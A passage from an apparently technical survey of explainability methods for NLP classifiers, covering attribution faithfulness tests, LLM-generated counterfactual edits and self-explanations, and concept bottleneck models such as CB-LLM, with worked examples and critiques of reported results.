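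Other replies change the test. EvalxNLP, the toolkit by Dhaini and colleagues, randomly blanks out parts of each word's representation instead of deleting whole words, and it blanks out more for important words. Basu and Chakraborty describe another method, F-Fidelity, which trains the classifier further on damaged texts so that it becomes familiar with them. This requires access to the classifier's parameters, and the test then applies to a slightly different model. The most direct solution is to replace the missing words with others that make a normal sentence.

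### Replacing words with fluent text

LIME-LLM keeps LIME's linear fit but has a language model write the copies. For each copy, it selects a different set of words to keep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the rest. Half of the 20 copies of each text are neutral, meaning the new words should preserve the label, and the other half should push the text towards another label. For example, if "excellent" is replaced in "The food was excellent but the service was slow", a neutral copy might use "delicious" and a copy of the other kind might use "awful".

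Mihaila and colleagues compared this with four other methods on BERT classifiers for sentiment (the SST-2 dataset), toxic language (HateXplain) and grammatical errors (CoLA). They used 50 correctly classified texts from each dataset and checked the scores against words that people marked. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would average 0.5.

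| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases by a language model) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest in every column, but its lead over integrated gradients on sentiment is small. On a second measure that gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, integrated gradients did better on two of the three datasets. LIME-LLM's results also depend on which model writes the copies. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of Claude, the toxic-language score fell to 0.550, below the score for integrated gradients.

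LIME's scores are far below 0.5, which suggests a systematic cause, perhaps in how the comparison handled positive and negative scores. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the low scores to broken text, but noise would move scores towards 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on toxic language, higher than any method in the table. The reported improvement of up to 135% over LIME is therefore hard to interpret.

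A more basic problem is that agreement with marked words measures plausibility, not faithfulness. LIME-LLM may have an advantage on this measure because it favours strong sentiment words when choosing what to replace in the label-changing copies. The explanation can therefore reflect a language model's idea of which words matter, even if the classifier ignores those words.

The mix of copies also affects the scores. Suppose replacing "excellent" with "delicious" leaves the probability at 0.90 and replacing it with "awful" lowers it to 0.10. If half the copies are of each kind, "excellent" contributes about 0.40. If all of them use "awful", it contributes 0.80. Fluent replacements avoid broken grammar, but they require choosing what to compare the word with, as do counterfactual explanations.

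### ICE and the choice of how to remove words

Basu and Chakraborty tested how much this decision matters. They applied two attribution methods, one based on attention weights and one on gradients, to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The English tasks were two kinds of sentiment analysis, news topic classification, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested sentiment analysis in six other languages. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset.

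They then measured how much of the prediction remained, on a scale where the output for an empty text is 0 and the original output is 1. In the restaurant example, if an empty text gets 0.50, keeping "food excellent" preserves (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 88% of the prediction. If an empty text gets 0.80, the same two words preserve only half, although plain sufficiency is 0.05 in both cases.

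The final score is a win rate, the share of 50 random selections of the same size that the explanation beats. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. Running only the deletion test would therefore suggest that the explanation is faithful, even though it does worse than random with replacement. On long film reviews, win rates were usually higher with replacement. Attention for the same model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement.

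The gap of 44 points is an extreme case. Across 21 combinations of models and short-text tasks, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence-pair task, the two win rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. A researcher can't know in advance whether the gap will be large, so it makes sense to run both tests and treat a large gap as a sign that the result depends on the test. The wording of the prompt can also change the win rate. GPT-2's win rate for attention on short sentiment texts fell from 72.7% to 43.4% when a minimal prompt replaced the standard one.

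Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of 56 combinations in English, about a third, did worse than random with deletion. Of these, 14 used gradients and 4 used attention. Most of the 18 were close to chance, and just two had win rates below 40%, which the paper's colour scale marks as "anti-faithful". Because ties count as losses, even a random explanation would score slightly below 50%. It is therefore safer to conclude that a third of the explanations showed no advantage over random words than that a third were actively misleading. Some explanations in other languages clearly failed, such as those for GPT-2 on French, which had a win rate of 15.8%.

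Win rates had almost no correlation with how well explanations matched the words that people marked (below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models tested), though only on the sentence-pair task. If this holds more widely, LIME-LLM's results against human markings are weak evidence about its faithfulness.

The main experiment did not include LIME or SHAP. In a smaller test on BERT, LIME's word selections beat random ones by a statistically significant margin on 11.4% of short sentiment texts and on none of the long film reviews. Gradients did so on 57.4% of the long reviews. Significance is hard to reach on short texts because they offer few distinct random selections, but the results on long reviews do not support treating LIME as a default standard.

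### Using attributions to check self-explanations

Some researchers use attributions as the standard for judging a language model's explanations of itself. AlMarri and colleagues prompted four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of financial data. They separately prompted each model to state whether a feature, such as a company's debt, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. They then computed SHAP scores for 250 cases per dataset and checked whether each feature's scores rose or fell with its value.

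The models' answers agreed with SHAP on 25% to 57% of features on average, while random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Gemma 2 did best, and asking it for a brief reason raised its agreement from 50% to 57%. That best result is only 27 of 47 features, which is better than chance but could easily be off by ten points. The models also answered a general question without seeing any case, so their answers were closer to expectations about finance than to explanations of particular predictions.

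In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for three models on loan data, but they covered only two features and judged the match by inspecting plots. The self-explanations mostly matched the SHAP scores. The exception was Gemma's explanation that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, because its SHAP scores were positive at high ratios.

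Admoni and colleagues instead compared attributions with each other. They had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer, then ranked the words of each question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation. An explanation is "self-consistent" if the two rankings are similar. This is an indirect test, since an explanation can depend on the right words and still say something false about them. Its advantage is that it can be run at scale, here on 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. An earlier version based on SHAP took more than four minutes per example, so 85,000 examples would have taken at least 236 days on one machine.

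The results depended heavily on the attribution method. For the larger model on one dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations that scored well under one method. Training with LIME raised the average on that dataset from 0.18 to 0.21, but such gains mostly did not carry over to the other method or to SHAP.

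The two methods also chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different kind of importance, but the figures are equally consistent with at least one ranking being mostly noise. Either way, an explanation that passes the test with LIME may fail it with integrated gradients.

### Whether SHAP can serve as the reference answer

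SHAP's guarantees cover how it divides a total among the features, but not how to compute the classifier's output when a feature is missing, and different ways of computing it lead to different scores. Suppose a loan classifier uses a customer's income in dollars and ignores a second column that gives the same income in euros. If SHAP replaces a missing dollar figure with one that matches the euro figure, the two columns get equal credit. If it uses a random customer's dollar figure instead, the dollar column gets all the credit. The self-explanation "I ignored the euro column" is then wrong by the first calculation and right by the second.

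*Beyond Demographic Parity* notes that SHAP uses the second calculation by default because the first is difficult to estimate. The second is usually the better choice for self-explanations, but it creates combinations that never occur in practice, such as a borrower with the best credit grade and the highest interest rate. This may explain why, in AlMarri and colleagues' credit-risk study, higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, a standard classifier for tabular data, but lowered it in all three language models. Lenders set interest rates largely by credit grade, so the score for either one alone is hard to interpret.

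The experiments also don't justify giving SHAP a special status, since LIME did better on comprehensiveness in Zhou and Shah's comparison. Disagreement between SHAP and a self-explanation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which of them is wrong. Researchers could test SHAP itself more reliably by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether SHAP detects it.

Many self-explanations are simpler to test directly. To test the explanation that more debt makes repayment less likely, a researcher can raise the debt figure in each case, run the model again and see whether its estimate falls. Testing 21 features on 250 cases this way takes 250 × 22 = 5,500 runs, a twentieth of what SHAP needed. Features that vary together, such as credit grade and interest rate, should be changed together, and the result is then their combined effect.

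## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the input that changes the classifier's prediction. Researchers also use edits purely as a measuring tool. They may raise a borrower's debt and run the classifier again to test someone else's explanation, or edit texts to measure a concept's effect or to test how well people can predict a classifier's output.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 fails to get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant then knows what to change, or has something specific to contest, without needing to understand the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how it works.

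### The nearest input with a different prediction

An income of a million pounds would also have secured the loan, so the definition needs a rule for choosing among the possible changes. Wachter and colleagues took theirs from the philosophical idea of the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual world. As an optimisation problem, the counterfactual for an input x is

x* = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

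where f gives the classifier's label and d measures the distance between two inputs. Among all inputs with a different label, the formula selects the one closest to the original.

When a classifier has more than two labels, a user can request a particular label y, and the condition becomes f(x′) = y. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, argue that this matches how people explain things, because people usually answer "why this rather than that?" If a classifier files an article about a football club's debts under "sport", the edit that moves it to "business" will differ from the edit that moves it to "politics".

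The closest counterfactual is not always the most useful. A loan applicant can't become ten years younger, even if that is the smallest change that would get the loan approved. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals and choosing a distance measure that suits the case.

Researchers normally can't be certain of finding the closest counterfactual for a text, because there are too many possible edits to check. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the nine-word restaurant review "The food was excellent but the service was slow" has 270,000 versions that replace one word and about 32 billion that replace two. Methods therefore generate a limited number of candidates, and researchers measure how good those are.

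### Validity, minimality and fluency

Ross and colleagues used three measures that have since become standard, although the exact formulas vary. Validity, or the flip rate, is the share of N texts for which the edit changes the label:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

The term in brackets counts as 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Minimality is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text (the Levenshtein distance), divided by the length of the original:

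minimality = Lev(x, x′) / |x|

Lower is better. The score can exceed 1 if the edited text is much longer than the original.

Fluency matters because a garbled text may change the label only by being garbled, which is also the main objection to deletion tests. Ross and colleagues hide each word in turn, measure how badly a separate language model predicts it, and average the losses:

fluency = loss(x′) / loss(x)

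A ratio near 1 means that the edited text is about as natural as the original. Many later papers report perplexity instead, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

If a language model gives every token a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Lower perplexity is not always better, although papers usually treat it that way. In *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus et al., 2025), the original film-review sentences had a perplexity of 310, and one generator's edits had 168. The edits were more predictable than the human-written originals, possibly because the generator replaced unusual phrasing that didn't need to change. Comparing each edit's perplexity with that of its original avoids rewarding such changes.

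The table shows the measures on the restaurant review, which the classifier originally labels "positive" with a probability of 0.90. The probabilities are invented.

| Edited review | Words changed | Minimality | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was average but the service was slow | 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 | Valid and minimal |
| The food was awful and the waiters were rude | 5 | 0.56 | 0.02 | Valid but far from minimal |
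| The food was good but the service was slow | 1 | 0.11 | 0.75 | Minimal in size but invalid |

The second edit shows only that the classifier can recognise a terrible review. The third is as small as an edit can be and has the same minimality score as the first, but it would not have changed the label.

Minimality is meaningful only for valid edits, but averaging it over valid edits alone favours a method that succeeds only on easy texts, where a tiny change is enough. It helps to also report a combined figure, such as the share of all reviews for which a method found a valid edit of at most two words. Suppose one generator finds a valid edit for 95% of reviews but needs no more than two words for only 40%, while another finds one for 55% and never needs more than two words. The second is better for an analyst who wants to know what tipped the decision.

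The choice of distance measure also affects how counterfactuals score. Counting changed words treats "good" and "average" as equally far from "excellent". Some researchers instead compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. This barely penalizes rewording that preserves the meaning, so an edit can score well even if it changes most of the words.

### MiCE and Polyjuice

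Ross and colleagues' method, MiCE, uses the classifier's gradients to help find a small edit. It first trains an editor, a language model that fills in blanks. MiCE uses the gradients to find the words that most affect the classifier's output and blanks them out. The editor learns to restore them from the remaining text and the label. To explain a prediction, MiCE gives the editor the opposite label. For the restaurant review, the editor might receive "negative: The food was ___ but the service was slow" and fill in "average".

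MiCE must also choose how much of the text to blank out. It runs a binary search over fractions between 0% and 55%, testing four fractions and 15 ways of filling the blanks at each. It keeps the three candidates with the highest probability of the requested label and edits them again, for up to three rounds, stopping when the label changes.

On film reviews, MiCE changed every label and edited 17.3% of the words on average. That is about 35 changes in a 200-word review, which is a lot to read as an explanation. Blanking out random words, instead of using gradients to choose them, also changed every label but required editing 25.7% of the words. The gradients therefore made the edits smaller, a difference that can't be seen from the flip rate alone. MiCE did worse on multiple-choice questions about a passage, where it changed 91.5% of the labels and edited 33.1% of the words.

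MiCE is a strong reference method for an encoder, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients. It also took about 15 seconds per film review in the original experiments.

Polyjuice, another early system, doesn't need access to the classifier. Its developers trained GPT-2, a small generative model, on pairs of original and edited texts so that users can request a kind of edit, such as a negation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that these edits become explanations only when someone runs the classifier on them and keeps the ones that change its prediction most. Another obstacle, noted in *TIGTEC* (2023), is that pairs of original and edited texts don't exist for every classification task.

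Wang, Feldhus and colleagues found that Polyjuice had flip rates of only 18.6% on news topics and 29% on film-review sentences. A new method that beats these figures has not achieved much, particularly if it was allowed to query the classifier and Polyjuice was not.

### Generating edits with large language models

Most recent methods prompt a large language model to write the edit. FIZLE, a common reference method, prompts the model to name the important words and then change them, or, in a simpler version, just to make a minimal edit. When Wang, Feldhus and colleagues ran FIZLE with Llama 3 8B on news articles, in 64.5% of cases the model named some words that did not appear in the article.

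FitCF uses the important words identified by an attribution method and adds a few examples of successful edits to the prompt. With Qwen 2.5 72B on news topics, it raised the flip rate from FIZLE's 21.5% to 77% when gradients supplied the words. However, the average edit grew from 22% of the original's length to 99%, which is close to a complete rewrite. With words from LIME, the flip rate was 45% and the average edit was 35% of the original's length.

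iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) describe in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, lets the generator try again after a failure. It works as follows on the restaurant review:

1. The explained model labels the review "positive", and iFlip sets "negative" as the target. The generator, a large language model, receives the review and both labels and writes a first edit, perhaps replacing "excellent" with "good".
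2. The explained model classifies the edited review. If the label is now "negative", iFlip returns the edit and stops. Here the probability of "positive" is still 0.75, so it continues.
3. The generator receives the original, the failed edit, both labels and some feedback, and writes a new edit. If it now replaces "excellent" with "average", the probability falls to 0.30 and the process ends. Otherwise steps 2 and 3 repeat up to a fixed limit.

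The feedback can be the probability the explained model assigns to its current label, a list of words with high attribution scores, or the generator's written critique of its own edit. Combinations of these were also tried.

With BERT as the explained model, iFlip's flip rate was on average a relative 78.8% higher than those of three earlier prompting methods, but its edits were about 5% less similar to the originals. Results differed greatly between tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B generated the edits using written feedback, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 92.4% with a single prompt to 99.6%, and the edits became slightly more similar to the originals. On news topics, the flip rate rose from 41.6% to 90.0%, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53.

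Much of the improvement seems to come from the extra attempts. With a smaller generator, OLMo 2 7B, a single prompt had a flip rate of 30.8% on news topics. Repeated attempts reached 74.2% without feedback, 73.5% with written feedback, 80.2% with words that had high SHAP scores, and 79.4% with randomly chosen words. On sentence pairs where the generator edited the first sentence, random words did better than every other kind of feedback. A fair comparison for iFlip therefore uses the same generator with the same number of attempts and no feedback. It should also stop at the first valid edit, because further changes sometimes restored the original label.

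Wang, Wang and Feldhus also asked three people to rate edits of ten news articles. iFlip averaged 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 for the single prompt. The study is tiny and measures plausibility. The flip rate is better evidence about the classifier, provided that the classifier itself determines whether the label changed.

### Why the explained model has to judge the flip

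Suppose the restaurant chain's encoder gives "The food was average but the service was slow" a probability of 0.30 for "positive", while a second classifier gives it 0.60. The edit correctly explains the encoder's prediction, but a researcher who judged it with the second classifier would count it as a failure. The researcher could just as easily accept an edit that doesn't change the encoder's prediction, even if the second classifier is more accurate.

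*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Five language models edited news articles, film-review sentences and sentence pairs using two prompting methods, and 15 models judged whether the labels had changed. The edits were meant to serve as additional training data, so they had to change the true label rather than a model's prediction. The researchers therefore used the judgments of 90 people as the reference. Even the best judge differed from the human judgments by 22.78 percentage points on average.

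The judges also disagreed with one another about the same edits. For one set of sentence pairs edited by Llama 3 8B, the flip rate was 71.5% based on Phi-4's labels, 37.7% based on Mistral Large's and 100% based on people's. On film-review sentences, the judges mostly overestimated the flip rate instead. For one set of edits by Llama 3 70B, that model's own labels gave a flip rate of 85.6%, compared with 42.2% for people. Because the direction of the error changes with the task, no constant correction could fix it. The human figures are imprecise, since each is based on only 45 edits and has a standard error of up to about 7 points, but this is too small to explain gaps of 40 points or more.

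Classifiers fine-tuned on the task were generally the most accurate on the original texts but often among the worst at matching human judgments on the edited ones. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary reviews may therefore be a poor substitute for human judges on edited reviews.

People are also the wrong judges of whether an edit explains a classifier's prediction. If the classifier changes its label to "negative" on an edited review that any reader would still call positive, the edit is valid, and it may be the most informative one because it exposes a mistake. FitCF's published flip rates have a similar problem. The important words came from a fine-tuned BERT classifier, but the language model that wrote the edits also judged whether they changed the label, so a high flip rate does not show that the edits explain BERT.

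The flip rate formula also needs the explained model's original prediction. *Truth or Twist?* compares the label after the edit with the true label, which suits training data. If that formula were used for explanations, a classifier with 85% accuracy would have a flip rate of 15% on unedited texts.

Unedited copies are a useful control for this reason, particularly with a prompted model whose answers vary from run to run. If the model labels a review "positive" in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A flip rate of 40% would then considerably overstate the effect of the edits. Researchers can remove most of this noise by setting the model to give its most likely answer, or by using the majority label from many runs.

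### Models that write counterfactuals for their own predictions

A language model that classifies a review can also write an edit that would change its own answer. This edit is a self-explanation, and anyone can check it by running the model on the edited review. The check needs a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could find the nearest valid edit exactly. They used short descriptions of people or houses with two to four features, and asked seven language models for a yes-or-no prediction. In the income task, the features were age and education, and the question was whether the person earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education there are only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers ran each model on all of them.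 They could then look up the closest person with a different prediction and calculate the excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x* is the nearest valid edit. Distance is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the edits on the income data were valid 97.14% of the time on average, but many were far too large. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tasks, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive enough, o3 often changed it to the largest house in the data, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

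When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would change their prediction, average validity on the income data fell to 36.30%. Their edits were now too small, such as replacing "excellent" with "good". Across all models and tasks, they found the nearest valid edit in 14.9% of cases on average, compared with 2.89% without the request for minimal edits. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

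Mayne and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the failures, mostly on one or two models. Unstable predictions could explain few of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits on income, since 91.4% of them remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty calculating distances can't be the whole cause, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. In 30 samples of written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer and often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

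*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas and colleagues, reports more favourable results. It covers ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, average validity across three prompts rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest.

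One of these prompts, the rationale prompt, had the model list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. It made edits smaller and more human-like but, according to Kalyvas and colleagues, less faithful. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, its flip rate was 63%, lower than the 65% when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its prediction, but higher than the 62% for a plain prompt. The clearest loss was for the three largest Qwen models on film reviews, where the average flip rate fell from 89% with the plain prompt to 80% with the rationale prompt.

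### Why the two studies differ

Model size can't explain much of the gap between these results. Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, and only 15% of its minimal edits were valid. Kalyvas and colleagues asked the closely related Llama 3.1 70B for minimal edits to film reviews, and 82% were valid even with the plain prompt.

The task is a more likely cause. Anyone who knows English can guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make a film review more positive, and almost any sentiment classifier will respond to the change. A model can therefore write a valid edit without knowing anything specific about its own behaviour. It can't use such general knowledge to work out the age at which a particular model starts to predict an income above $50,000. Researchers could test this explanation by having a different model write the edits. If those edits change the explained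 model's label just as often, the high flip rate reflects general knowledge of language rather than self-knowledge.

The studies also measured minimality against different reference points. Mayne and colleagues compared each edit with the nearest valid one, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues compared it only with the original text. An edit that keeps 85% of a review may still be larger than necessary if changing one word would have been enough. In an example from the prompts Kalyvas and colleagues used, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which reverses all three criticisms. Some of the edits that count as close in their study might have a large excess distance, which nobody was able to compute. The choice of distance formula seems to matter less, since validity remained below 16% when Mayne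 and colleagues tried three other formulas with Llama 3.3 70B on house prices.

Only one of the studies found a benefit from size, because they tested different ranges of models. The steep gains in Kalyvas and colleagues' results come mainly from models that start out very poor. Between Qwen's versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters, validity with the plain prompt rose only from 92% to 94% on film reviews and fell slightly on sentence pairs. Mayne and colleagues tested no models below 27 billion parameters and found no clear relationship with general ability. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so neither establishes how well the newest ones would do.

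Training can also ease the trade-off between validity and minimality. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write several edits for each text, ranked the edits by whether they changed the label and how small they were, and trained the models to prefer the best over the worst. Across four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven languages, validity was 12.55% higher in relative terms than with a step-by-step prompt, and the edits stayed at least as close to the originals on average. The gains are modest, and because the training changes the model's parameters, researchers would have to check that the model still assigns the labels they set out to explain.

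### What a valid counterfactual proves

If replacing "excellent" with "average" changes a review's label to "negative", then that replacement was sufficient to change the label, given the rest of the review. This is a measured fact about the model being explained, but it covers only that replacement in that review. Replacing "excellent" with "superb" might not change the label, and neither might replacing "excellent" with "average" in another review.

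The edit does not show that "excellent" was the only or main reason for the prediction. Replacing "slow" with "terrible" might also lower the probability of "positive" below 0.50, although "slow" was never a reason for the label. Adding "I will never go back" could have the same effect without changing any of the original words. All of these edits would be valid, and the formula selects one only by distance.

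A larger edit shows even less about its individual parts. The version with awful food and rude waiters contains five changes, and the flip shows only that they are sufficient together. A researcher can remove the unnecessary changes by restoring the original words one at a time and keeping each restoration if the label stays "negative". This takes five runs of the classifier and might leave only "awful". The result can depend on the order, because if bad food and rude waiters are each sufficient alone, whichever the researcher tries to remove last will stay in the edit.

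Collecting many counterfactuals gives a broader picture, but how often a kind of edit appears among them can reflect the generator as well as the classifier. Suppose that 400 of 500 valid edits to restaurant reviews change a word about food. The classifier may be especially sensitive to food, or the generator may try those words first. Counting failed attempts helps to distinguish the two possibilities. If edits to food words succeed on 400 of 1,000 attempts and edits to service words on 100 of 250, both succeed 40% of the time, so the counts are not evidence that food matters more.

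## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) shows more directly whether food matters more than service, because anyone can read the weight of each concept. The weights explain a prediction only if the concept scores measure what their names suggest, which is hard to guarantee.

### Two functions and an intervention

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, write a CBM as a function f from the text x to the concept scores and a function g from the scores to the label:

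c = f(x)

label = g(c) = g(f(x))

Usually g is a weighted sum that people can read, while f is a large network that they can't.

Suppose f gives the review "The food was excellent but the service was slow" a score of 0.95 for "praises the food" and 0.90 for "complains about the service". If g has weights of +4.0 and −2.0 and a constant of 0.2, the total is

0.2 + 4.0 × 0.95 − 2.0 × 0.90 = 2.2

which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The explanation is that the praise contributed +3.8 and the complaint −1.8.

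In an intervention, someone changes a concept score by hand and recomputes the label. Setting "praises the food" to 0 lowers the total to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17, so the label becomes "negative". Interventions can also correct mistakes. If f had wrongly given the complaint a score of 0.10, the probability would have been 0.98, and changing the score to 0.90 would bring the probability back to 0.90.

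These results are certain because they follow from the arithmetic of g, but they don't show how the model would label a different review. If the customer had not praised the food, f might also have given the complaint a lower score, say 0.60, and the probability would then be 0.27 instead of 0.17.

### From human labels to automatic concepts

The first CBMs, in 2020, classified images, and people had to label the concepts in the training data. Text Bottleneck Models (TBM), from 2023, instead use GPT-4 to propose concepts and score every text on them. A linear model then predicts the label from those scores. C3M, also from 2023, combines human-annotated concepts with concepts that ChatGPT proposes and labels, then trains BERT or GPT-2 to predict them.

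Both approaches are expensive on large datasets. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that TBM's experiments used only 250 texts per dataset because each text needs several GPT-4 queries. Their model, CB-LLM, which they presented at ICLR in 2025, replaces these queries with a similarity score that takes little compute, and it can train on more than 500,000 texts.

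Other work has focused on finding better concepts. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had social scientists choose adjectives that describe hate speech and replies to it, then used a language model to score how well each adjective fits a text. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng et al., 2025) uses a language model to suggest concepts and a statistical search to decide which to keep. CT-CBM (2025) takes its candidate concepts from the network's activations. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *ANYBOTTLE* that CT-CBM adds these concepts in order of importance until a side path for the remaining information stops improving.

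AnyBottle starts from a large pool of unnamed patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations, and uses a black-box classifier as a teacher. In each round, it adds the pattern that best accounts for the part of the teacher's output that the patterns already selected miss. It names the few dozen selected patterns only after the last round. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) also names concepts last. It attaches small modules to several layers of a network, trains them on the task, and names each resulting score based on the phrases that raise it most.

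*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) keeps the older order of features first, then label. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a news article contains sports terminology, and checks each text for them. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these features. Over 15 rounds, Claude replaces features that contribute little with new ones aimed at the classifier's mistakes.

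A concept's name may not match its score, either because the name was chosen first and training produced a score that doesn't fit it, or because the name was chosen afterward and was a wrong guess about what the score measures.

### How CB-LLM is trained

CB-LLM deserves a closer look because it is a common comparison for newer text CBMs, and because one of its steps weakens its explanations. Sun and colleagues train it in five steps:

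1. **Generate concepts.** For each label, they give ChatGPT four examples, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews, and ask for more features typical of that label. This produces between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
2. **Score the concepts.** An embedding model, E, turns each text and each concept's name into a list of numbers. The score of concept i is the dot product of the two lists, sᵢ(x) = E(cᵢ) · E(x), which is high when their meanings are similar.
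3. **Correct the scores.** The corrected score equals sᵢ(x) if that is positive and concept i came from the list for the text's true label. Otherwise it is 0.
4. **Train the concept layer.** They add a layer with one output per concept to an encoder such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and train both so that the outputs resemble the corrected scores.
5. **Train the label layer.** They set negative outputs to 0 and train a weighted sum to predict the label, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A concept's contribution to a label is its weight multiplied by its score.

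The second step greatly reduces computation. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries with 14 labels, asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take about 267 million queries (560,000 × 476). The embedding model needs only 560,000 + 476 runs, which took about 1.7 hours.

### Accuracy with and without the correction

The table shows the share of test texts that each model labelled correctly, with RoBERTa as the encoder. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and AG News contains news articles on four topics.

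| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| Rebuilt rival (TBM and C3M) | 0.9270 | 0.9534 | 0.8972 | 0.9843 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

With the correction, CB-LLM is about as accurate as the black box. On SST2, it classifies ten fewer of the 1,821 test sentences correctly. An earlier workshop version, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), reported CB-LLM ahead, with an accuracy of 0.9473 compared with 0.9418 for RoBERTa. The result is slightly weaker with GPT-2 as the underlying model, where the corrected version trails the black box by 1.9 percentage points on AG News.

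The comparison with TBM and C3M is much less convincing. Sun and colleagues combined the two methods into one baseline and labelled the concepts with Llama 3 8B instead of the GPT models used in the original methods. They also labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset, because labelling that many took between 3 and 9 hours. CB-LLM had concept scores for all 560,000 training texts on Yelp.

Even so, with RoBERTa the rival was more accurate than the uncorrected CB-LLM on every dataset except AG News. The paper describes the uncorrected version as significantly better than the rival, but this holds for all four datasets only with GPT-2. With RoBERTa, CB-LLM's clear lead therefore depends on the correction, which the rival did not receive. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same 1,000 texts and apply the correction to both or to neither.

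### How the correction uses the label

The restaurant review shows why the correction is a problem. Suppose the embedding model gives it 0.60 for "Delicious food", 0.55 for "Slow service" and 0.15 for "Clean and inviting ambiance". The review's true label is "positive", based on the customer's rating, and "Slow service" comes from the list for negative reviews, so the correction changes that score to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. CB-LLM then learns to score "Slow service" at 0 for a review that says the service was slow, and "Clean and inviting ambiance" at 0.15 although the customer never mentioned the ambiance.

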